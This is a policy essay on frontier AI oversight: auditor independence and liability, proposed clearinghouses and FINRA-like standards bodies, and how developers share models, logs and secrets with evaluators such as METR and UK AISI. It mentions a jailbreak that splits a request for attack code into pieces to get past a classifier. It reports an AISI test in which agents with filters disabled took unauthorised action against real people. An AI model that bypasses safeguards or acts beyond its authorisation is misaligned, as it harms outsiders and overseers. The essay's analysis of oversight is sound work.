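Lawmakers also have to decide who can sue an auditor. Under the June draft, nobody could sue a licensed auditor for losses caused by a model it had audited. The FRONTIER Act keeps broad immunity but allows claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). There is a good argument for some protection, because an auditor that earns $1 million from an audit can't insure itself against the damage a frontier model might do, and might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. But the Act's immunity seems too broad, because it also protects careless auditors. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who followed best practice, and they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. They also worry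 that developers will sue over honest but damaging findings. Obernolte's office describes the draft's immunity as covering losses from the model, so it may protect an overly lenient auditor better than a strict one.

Amodei's June 2026 proposal would make third-party tests mandatory and let the government block a release based on the results. Congress would then have to decide who licenses the testers and who pays them. Those choices would matter more than in Illinois, because a lenient or hostile tester could determine whether a product reaches the market.

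### How auditors lose their independence

Illinois, SB 813 and the federal draft all let developers hire their own auditors. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the result, which prevents a crude form of bribery. But an auditor may still be lenient with a client to win next year's contract. Other fields usually limit any one client to about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but that limit is hard to apply in such a small industry. A firm that audited five frontier developers at the same price and had no other work would get 20% of its income from each. To bring that down to 15%, it would need other work worth a third as much as its frontier audits. To reach 10%, it would need other work worth as much as those audits. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

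Developers can also shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose five firms are qualified and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer with flawed safeguards that picks a firm at random has a 20% chance of getting a clean opinion. If it can quietly get a preliminary view from all five and hire the most favourable, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the firms' mistakes are independent. The Illinois bill does not require an audit report to disclose whether the developer first approached a stricter firm.

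An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, and barred them from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official digest of the final law mentions neither rule. According to the digest, the law has a general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence, but it bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. They could apparently ask for one as soon as the audit ends.

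The longer waiting period would have had a drawback, because few people know enough to do this work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, illustrates how small the field is. Since contributing to it, one writer has moved to Anthropic and one adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. Ball also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did Conrad Stosz of the AI evaluator Transluce. None of this is improper, and the two who moved were not auditing their new employers, but the same few people are helping to design the rules, evaluate the models and staff the companies.

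People who share a background may also share blind spots. An auditor who has spent years in AI laboratories may accept without much thought that every model has narrow jailbreaks, while an engineer at a water company might find one intolerable. Auditors who entered the field because they fear an AI catastrophe may pay too little attention to how many honest programmers a classifier blocks. Cooling-off periods don't help, because they only address loyalty to an employer. Adding people from outside the field to the audit team, such as someone who has run a water treatment plant, would help more. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which would also ease the shortage.

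The shortage will soon have practical effects because six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of December. If they all want the same few firms, the auditors may have to rush their work or turn clients away. Training more auditors will not be enough by itself, since opinions based on poor tests deserve little trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

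An auditor judging a dispute between a developer and a government has to be independent of both. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department revoke an auditor's licence for lacking independence, breaking the rules or using obsolete methods. Those grounds are sensible, but methods in this field age so fast that an official could probably call almost any auditor's methods obsolete. The department also issued the June order against Fable 5, and an auditor it licensed would have had reason to hesitate before reporting that the bypass was trivial.

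### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay for audits but not choose their auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditing firms, collects fees from developers that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each audit. Part of the money would help new firms enter the market. The Federation argues that safety claims now rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This fairly describes most private testing but overlooks government testers such as UK AISI.

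Pooled fees would deal well with the problem of developers paying their own auditors. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the clearinghouse could buy a $1 million audit of each and have $5 million left for repeat audits and for training new auditors. A developer that disliked its auditor's opinion couldn't punish the firm by cancelling the contract, though it could still offer jobs to the firm's best people.

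Neutral assignment would prevent shopping. In the example with five firms, it would bring the chance of a clean opinion on flawed safeguards back down from 67% to 20%. A simple lottery would sometimes send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a hacking problem, so the clearinghouse should probably draw at random from firms that have the right skills and no conflict of interest. If only two or three firms qualify, the developer can often guess which one will be assigned. Random assignment also doesn't help if all five firms would miss the same flaw.

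The weakest part of the plan is that joining is voluntary. A careful company might join because customers value an assigned auditor's approval more than that of an auditor the company chose. The company that most needs a strict audit would have the best reason to stay out, and members that disliked their results could threaten to leave. Compulsory fees would solve this, and they wouldn't depart far from current law, since Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running SB 315. A state could charge developers for the audits in the same way and choose the auditors itself.

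The clearinghouse would also operate under direct government oversight, so it would make auditors more independent of developers than of the government. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and increased partisan influence on them. It therefore proposes that agencies oversee private auditors instead of testing models themselves. This would give a president less direct control over test results, but a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors got the work.

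Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, similar to the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It could have a second team repeat some audits with the same access and compare the results. This would catch leniency whatever its cause, including friendly relationships that no disclosure rule covers. They would let several governments appoint and remove its board members so that no single government controls it. That would make its opinions more credible in a dispute with Washington, but Washington might then be less willing to give it any legal power.

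Compulsory pooled fees, assigned auditors and repeat audits would remove most of the financial reasons for an auditor to favour a developer. These measures would also require more qualified auditors than seem to exist now, because every repeat audit uses people who could be doing a first one. While the profession is small, it probably makes sense to use repeat audits mainly for disputed opinions.

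### What an opinion cannot settle

If the law sets a standard for adequate safeguards, an auditor can conclude that a developer's safeguards fail to meet it. Without a legal standard, an auditor who calls the safeguards adequate is giving a personal view about how much risk other people should bear, and a government has no particular reason to defer to that view.

Even a careful audit opinion based on a clear standard can only inform a dispute with a government, unless a law makes the opinion binding. The penalty provisions of the Illinois bill don't make a clean audit a defence, so the attorney general could presumably sue a developer that had just passed one. A California court can weigh an audit and still rule against the company. A favourable audit of Fable 5 would have given Anthropic better evidence than its own tests, but it would not by itself have deprived the Commerce Department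 of its export-control powers on 12 June. Under Amodei's proposal, a bad result could lead the government to block a release, but a good one would guarantee permission only if Congress wrote that into the statute.

Congress would be unwise to go that far, because an auditor can miss something an intelligence agency knows. A more modest law could apply when an agency restricts a model despite a licensed auditor's favourable opinion, and require the agency to explain in writing which finding it rejects and why. In an emergency, the explanation could follow after a short delay.

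## An industry self-regulatory body

A developer can ignore an auditor's opinion unless a law or a contract gives it force. A self-regulatory organisation could provide that force. An industry runs or funds such a body, which sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. Most proposals for AI copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees roughly 3,000 US brokerage firms. Most of FINRA's power comes from federal law, and the AI proposals differ mainly in how much of that law they would copy.

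### How FINRA works

Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA. Members pay fees based largely on their revenue, staff and trading, and the Act requires FINRA to divide these fees fairly among them. FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, which can also change them.

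FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and can demand documents and testimony, but they can't issue subpoenas. Firms cooperate because FINRA can suspend or expel a member that refuses, and an expelled firm has to give up most of its business.

Suppose the examiners conclude that a broker has been charging customers hidden fees. Many firms would settle, but if this one contests the charge, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint and a panel hears the case. The panel usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience, and it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which considers the facts and the law again from the beginning and may reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. The last step is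 a federal appeals court. A fully contested case can take years, and most penalties don't take effect while the council and the SEC consider the appeals.

An industry could set up much of this by contract, since companies can agree to pay fees, open their records and accept a panel's decisions. But only Congress can make membership compulsory, give the SEC control over the rules and create the appeal from a private panel to a public agency and the courts. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight distinguish a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation. The Frontier Model Forum has none of these, although the article counts every major frontier developer except xAI as a member.

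The SEC's control over the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies has grown over time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that self-regulation left gaps and that Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power to review discipline, rewrite rules and enforce the law directly. An AI body that starts with light supervision could also come under tighter government control.

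The Constitution may also limit how much power Congress can delegate to a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a company out of business without government review. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would raise a similar problem, so Congress would probably have to let an agency review each refusal quickly. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier sees a serious argument for delegating to private experts but warns that its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

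### Three versions for AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen Standards Body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. Hassabis does not specify who would appoint the board or whether the independent members would hold a majority.

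The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier-class. It would then test those models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help on national security. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them private.

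At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it was foreign or open. Hassabis would let the body set the pass mark and describes no way to appeal.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan inside the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the new regulator would answer to the SEC and that Wall Street firms would help AI companies set the standards. Including banks is a good idea because a hacking campaign would hurt them, which gives them a reason to resist weak safeguards. In July it was still unclear how the regulator would be funded, what it would test and what the SEC would do.

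By September the plan may have changed. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes the Treasury's proposed body as reporting to a Treasury official. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration, which stalled the companies' hopes for a body with federal oversight. It is unclear whether that order contained the Treasury's plan.

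The companies have since gone ahead by themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

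| | FINRA | Hassabis's Standards Body | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government, agency unspecified | SEC or a Treasury official; accounts differ | None |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary review, later a condition of US release | Not public | Three founders; terms for others not public |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Unclear in July | Not public |
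| Strongest power | Expelling a firm | Eventually, keeping a model off the US market | Not public | Not public |
| Appeal | Council, SEC, courts | None described | Not public | Not public |

The White House then settled for voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies agreed to the accord under which six companies will hire external auditors. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan built on independent audits and each company's internal controls, neither of which gives one developer any authority over another. Trump's description to reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," is therefore not quite accurate (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

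### Expertise, speed and distance from the White House

Industry money could pay for the specialists and computing power that government testers lack. FINRA isn't bound by civil service pay scales, and an AI body could also offer salaries closer to what developers pay.

A private body could also update its tests faster than an agency usually changes its regulations. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates at first. But copying FINRA closely would lose some of that speed, because the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule change. An AI body on the same timetable could be two or three updates behind by the time it got a decision. It might work better if the public regulator approved the aims and pass marks, and the body could change individual tests without asking.

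The argument about distance from the White House comes mainly from Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. He writes that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. A body under the SEC would be one step further from the president, who couldn't fire its testers but could replace the commissioners who approve its rules and hear its appeals.

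Gadinis would therefore model AI oversight on accounting rather than brokerage. An independent board would write a standard for frontier developers, and auditors would check whether each one met it. He thinks the companies already have many of the necessary procedures. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the companies can't provide independent confirmation that such reviews happen.

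In his account, accounting bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and for about 25 years it was "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their links to firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

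This is a good design for protecting a standard from both industry and politicians, but historically it depended heavily on a public regulator. The club reformed only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules, and companies follow accounting standards largely because governments and stock exchanges require it. An AI standards board would need similar outside pressure, which in the United States would now come from agencies that, on Gadinis's own reading, the president controls.

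Supporters and sceptics also disagree about whether other countries would accept a private body. Frazier thinks they may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body judge international standards. Both could be right, since allies cut off by the June order have reason to distrust Washington but no particular reason to trust Google instead. Foreign experts on the board would help, especially if American companies couldn't remove them.

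### Capture, weak sanctions and the exclusion of rivals

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the Treasury, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

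The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, gives some support to both halves of that view. In the mid-1990s, US antitrust officials accused large Nasdaq dealers of keeping their profit margins artificially wide. The dealers were members of the association, which was supposed to police them. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to do so and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC forced the association to improve, including by giving outsiders a larger role in running it. The Standards Authority, as planned, would have no public supervisor to force such improvements.

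FINRA now requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues consider this incomplete protection because of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests shift until the board no longer reflects the public's priorities. They propose that separate organisations, with separate funding, write the standards, build the testing tools and evaluate models. Hassabis's proposed body would not meet that condition, because it would both write and run the tests, mostly with industry money.

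A small membership makes capture harder to prevent. FINRA can expel almost any of its 3,000 members and lose little fee income. If three companies shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, it would lose a third of its income by expelling one. One founder, Google, has also invested billions of dollars in another, Anthropic. Neutral funding held in advance, such as an endowment covering several years of costs, would weaken a member's threat to withdraw.

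Smaller developers worry instead that the body would be too hard on them. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Fixed costs alone could favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups, but the rules would start to apply to a start-up just as it became a serious competitor. Fees that rise with revenue, like FINRA's, would reduce the problem.

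Competition law gives an excluded rival some protection. US law generally allows companies to agree on safety standards, but not to use them to shut out competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, who also sat on the society's committee, helped produce a letter from the society suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable. A standards authority that failed a start-up's model on the advice of Google's engineers could face a similar lawsuit, even if the engineers were right.

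A joint slowdown would carry even greater legal risk. Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes could coordinate one among frontier developers if necessary. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what competition law exists to prevent, and a good motive may not excuse it. The same problem could arise if developers jointly refused to sell the Department of War a model for autonomous weapons. Congress could write an exemption, and close government supervision can sometimes protect an industry body from competition claims. Without that supervision, the founders would have a weaker defence, which may be one reason they wanted federal oversight.

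### A member that rejects a finding

Suppose the developer in the pump-controller example belongs to one of these bodies. The body finds that the developer's classifier is inadequate because users can get attack code by splitting a request into a dozen pieces. The developer replies that the standard covers only universal jailbreaks.

A body with FINRA's powers could order a developer to fix a jailbreak and, if necessary, expel it from the market. The developer would get a hearing, an internal appeal, an agency review and a court review. This process is fair but far too slow, because the jailbreak could keep working for years if the order were suspended during the appeals. If the order took effect immediately, the developer might win only after the model had become obsolete. The body would need to impose a temporary remedy, such as limiting only the affected requests, and reach a decision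 within weeks.

In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could release a model despite an adverse finding. In the second stage, an adverse finding would block release, and the developer could not appeal it unless the founders or Congress added a procedure for doing so. They should write that procedure before the tests become compulsory.

The Standards Authority would have to rely on whatever its members had agreed to by contract. Suppose the repair would cost the developer $30 million in lost business, while the damage to its reputation from leaving the body would cost it $5 million. The developer would have a good financial reason to resign. The body could make resigning more expensive by publishing its finding, particularly if banks, hospitals or insurers refused to deal with developers outside the scheme. But this might not deter a company that sells mainly to consumers.

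A fair panel would also be hard to find. FINRA can choose from thousands of people who know the business and don't compete directly with the accused firm, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A panel member from a rival might want to hurt the developer, or might go easy on it hoping for similar treatment later. Academic researchers, security professionals and someone from the water industry would make a more credible panel, with the developers' engineers appearing only as witnesses.

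### A government that rejects an approval

If the Standards Authority had existed in June and approved Fable 5, the Commerce Department could still have issued its order, as it could have after a favourable audit. The SEC can likewise bring its own case against a broker that FINRA has cleared. Even a body under the SEC would not bind the Commerce Department unless Congress changed the law on export controls.

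The approval might still have improved the argument, because officials and Anthropic would have had a written test and a pass mark that predated the dispute. Hassabis's body would also work with developers on critical vulnerabilities found after release, so officials could have sent it Amazon's report before threatening a shutdown.

But the officials would have had little reason to trust a body that Anthropic helped found. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both considered the government's summer interventions excessive, so two of the three founders had already taken a side. Because the body excludes the White House, politicians have less influence over its findings but can also dismiss them more easily.

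Hassabis's version has an advantage here because federal agencies would take part in the tests. An agency that knew about a foreign group targeting pump controllers could warn of the danger before release. If it raised no objection then but tried to withdraw the model three days later, it would have to cite something new. In June it could have cited Amazon's report, and the argument would then have been about whether that report changed the result.

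Publicly approving the standard would constrain the government further. When the SEC approves a FINRA rule, it endorses the rule before anyone applies it to a particular firm. If a federal agency had approved a pass mark for safeguards in the same way, officials who wanted to override a favourable result would have to argue that the model had failed the test, that the testers had missed something, or that the government's own standard was too weak.

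## Sharing models, evidence and secrets with evaluators

When a developer and a government disagree about a safeguard, they hold most of what any evaluator needs. The developer has the model, the classifier and records of how people use them. The government may have a working bypass, intelligence about attackers and a rule for what counts as good enough. Both have reasons to withhold things, and some of those reasons are good.

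### What each side has to hand over

| Item | Supplier | What an evaluator cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards on | Developer | Whether the bypass works on the product customers use |
| The model with its safeguards off | Developer | How much the safeguards prevent, and how bad a complete failure would be |
| Classifier details | Developer | Whether a failure is isolated or a gap that other techniques could also use |
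| Misuse logs | Developer | Whether anyone has already used the technique |
| Internal test results | Developer | Whether the evaluator's own results are typical, and what the developer knew |
| Staff time | Developer | Whether an odd result is a real failure or a mistake in the test setup |
| Evidence of the bypass | Government | Whether the reported bypass exists at all |
| Threat assessment | Government | Whether a realistic attacker would gain from it |
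| Threshold | Government | Whether the result is a pass or a fail |

Misuse logs are most useful for deciding how urgent a problem is. If 40 accounts have already used the pump-controller technique, the ministry has a strong case for taking the model offline immediately. If the logs contain no sign of it, the developer has a better case for keeping the model online during the repair, though the monitoring may have missed the technique for the same reason the classifier did.

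An evaluator who knows exactly what triggers a classifier's blocks will find bypasses that most attackers never would, which can make the classifier look worse than it is. Evaluators should therefore report two sets of results, one from before they learned how the classifier works and one from after.

To reproduce a bypass, the developer and the evaluator need the exact prompts, the model version, the outputs and the number of failed attempts. A verbal description, which is all Anthropic says it got from the government in June, is rarely enough. Officials can share the threat assessment without revealing its source. An evaluator can design a good test knowing only that a competent group is studying one brand of controller and has no working attack code yet. But the developer needs to know the threshold. If officials keep it secret, as they have with the US framework, an evaluator can measure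 how often an attack succeeds, but the developer can't tell whether that rate is acceptable.

### Levels of access

Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test through an ordinary account, so GAO could test four chatbots without warning their developers. The results apply directly to the public product. But the evaluator often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier intervened, and the developer may suspend the account before testing is finished.

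Evaluators learn more from a test version with some safeguards switched off, but this access can endanger outsiders. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which the institute gave AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Cutting the agents off from the internet would prevent such actions but make the test less realistic.

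Internal documents help an evaluator check the developer's reasoning. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report along with some non-public material. It agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer to an internal survey as negative. Reviewers who see only a report have to trust its figures. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

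Evaluators get the closest access by working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. Evaluators in that position can ask the engineer who built a classifier why it missed something, and they may come across documents that nobody thought to send them. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Repeatable tests are especially useful in a dispute because a second evaluator can check the result without working inside the company.

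Evaluators could probably settle most disputes over a jailbreak with a test version of the model that has adjustable safeguards, the relevant logs and a few hours of an engineer's time. On-site inspection is more useful for claims that outsiders can't test, such as how securely a company stores its model or how fast its research is advancing.

### Protecting secrets

A developer's trade secrets include how it trained the model and how its classifier works. An evaluator can study these in a secure room, on the developer's computers, and leave with only the notes it needs. This also protects the developer if the evaluator has security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that kept copies of several developers'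 secrets would be a very attractive target. But in a secure room, the developer can see which files the evaluator opens and may guess the findings early.

Logs contain personal data as well as evidence of misuse. People paste medical letters, passwords and their employers' code into chatbots, and privacy laws limit what a company may do with such records. The evaluator could write a search, such as one for requests about a particular brand of controller, and have the developer run it on all the logs and return the counts. The evaluator could then read a small random sample of the matches in the secure room. This would be better than having the developer remove the names and hand over only the conversations its monitoring flagged, because that would leave out any misuse the monitoring missed.

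When an agency cites classified intelligence as evidence of a threat, an expert with a security clearance who works for neither the agency nor the developer should read it and tell both sides whether it supports the claim. The government would still control who has a clearance, so the developer should have some say in choosing the expert.

Confidentiality terms should cover how recipients may use the information as well as whether they may publish it. This matters most when the recipient is a government. A list of a model's early users helps officials judge who might misuse the model, but it also helps them decide who gets access. In July, the administration began dictating which organisations could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official said it does not approve companies'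 releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

Everyone else depends on a public summary, so it should state what kind of information has been redacted, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. It should also state what access the evaluator had and include any objection from either party.

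### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest assessment of Anthropic tested these arrangements, although it examined how much AI was accelerating the company's development of new AI, not the company's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on headcount and how employees used AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of the data, which includes measures of training methods and computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

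METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence that readers can see comes from an index of test scores, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

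METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it had removed confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

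Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A description of which research steps AI speeds up most would help competitors, and faster competitors would add to the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic alone decided on them. A second reviewer, acceptable to both sides, could read the full text and say whether each redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published without them. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the company, which could get the evidence to legislators without making it public.

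Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. This is arguably worse than a redaction, because METR didn't get the answer either. An access agreement should fix the scope at the start and require the developer to explain publicly why it narrows that scope.

METR worked without a fee but was not fully independent. It acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

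The access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in research from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR seems right, because such measurements are too uncertain for a figure of 1.97 to show whether the true speed-up was above or below two.

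METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

### American testing before British testing

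A developer willing to give an evaluator access may still withhold it because its government objects. In early September, Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not link the decision to the institute's July findings about Mythos 5.

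The likely reason became public about two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to ensure US systems were secure first, and described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before its June launch, so either the policy began after that test or US agencies had already tested the model.

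The request became public two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test the new models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The administration then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The interruption therefore lasted about a month. The original request was informal, so officials could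 easily make another.

There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies test a new model first. The model may find flaws in US government systems, and fewer people could exploit them if the agencies made repairs before anyone else got the model. But waiting for an American review with no deadline could prevent UK AISI, one of the best testers of safeguards, from testing the model until after the launch. The US government, which might restrict the model, would then be the only government to have tested it before launch. A fixed head start, perhaps a week, would give US agencies time to begin repairs and still let UK AISI test the model before release.

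### How a jailbreak report should travel

Someone who finds a jailbreak should normally tell the developer first, because the developer can confirm and fix it fastest. Anthropic set up a programme for reports about Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies. It also said in June that it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

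The developer should then reproduce the jailbreak, score its severity and reply to the finder within a day or two. A minor jailbreak can stay between them. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It should alert the government and any independent evaluator at the same time. If the developer doesn't reply or scores the jailbreak suspiciously low, the finder needs somewhere else to report it. In June, Amazon's warning reached the White House during a call about something else, so a single designated government office would be preferable.

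Other developers need to know the jailbreak technique if it might work on their models, but they don't need the attack code it produced. The owners of vulnerable software need to know about the flaw, but not the jailbreak that found it. Amazon's report contained both kinds of information. Splitting such a report would give each recipient only what it can act on, and would limit leaks by reducing the number of recipients for each part. If 20 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a technique in a given month, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 18%. With five recipients, it is about 5%.

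The White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies in July for cyber vulnerabilities. It seems well suited to passing on software flaws, but jailbreaks may need a separate channel. Competition law shouldn't prevent developers from telling each other about a dangerous technique. The antitrust risk grows if their engineers also discuss release dates, prices or the cost of a stricter classifier, since rivals could use that information to coordinate. A neutral intermediary that forwards only the technical details would help.

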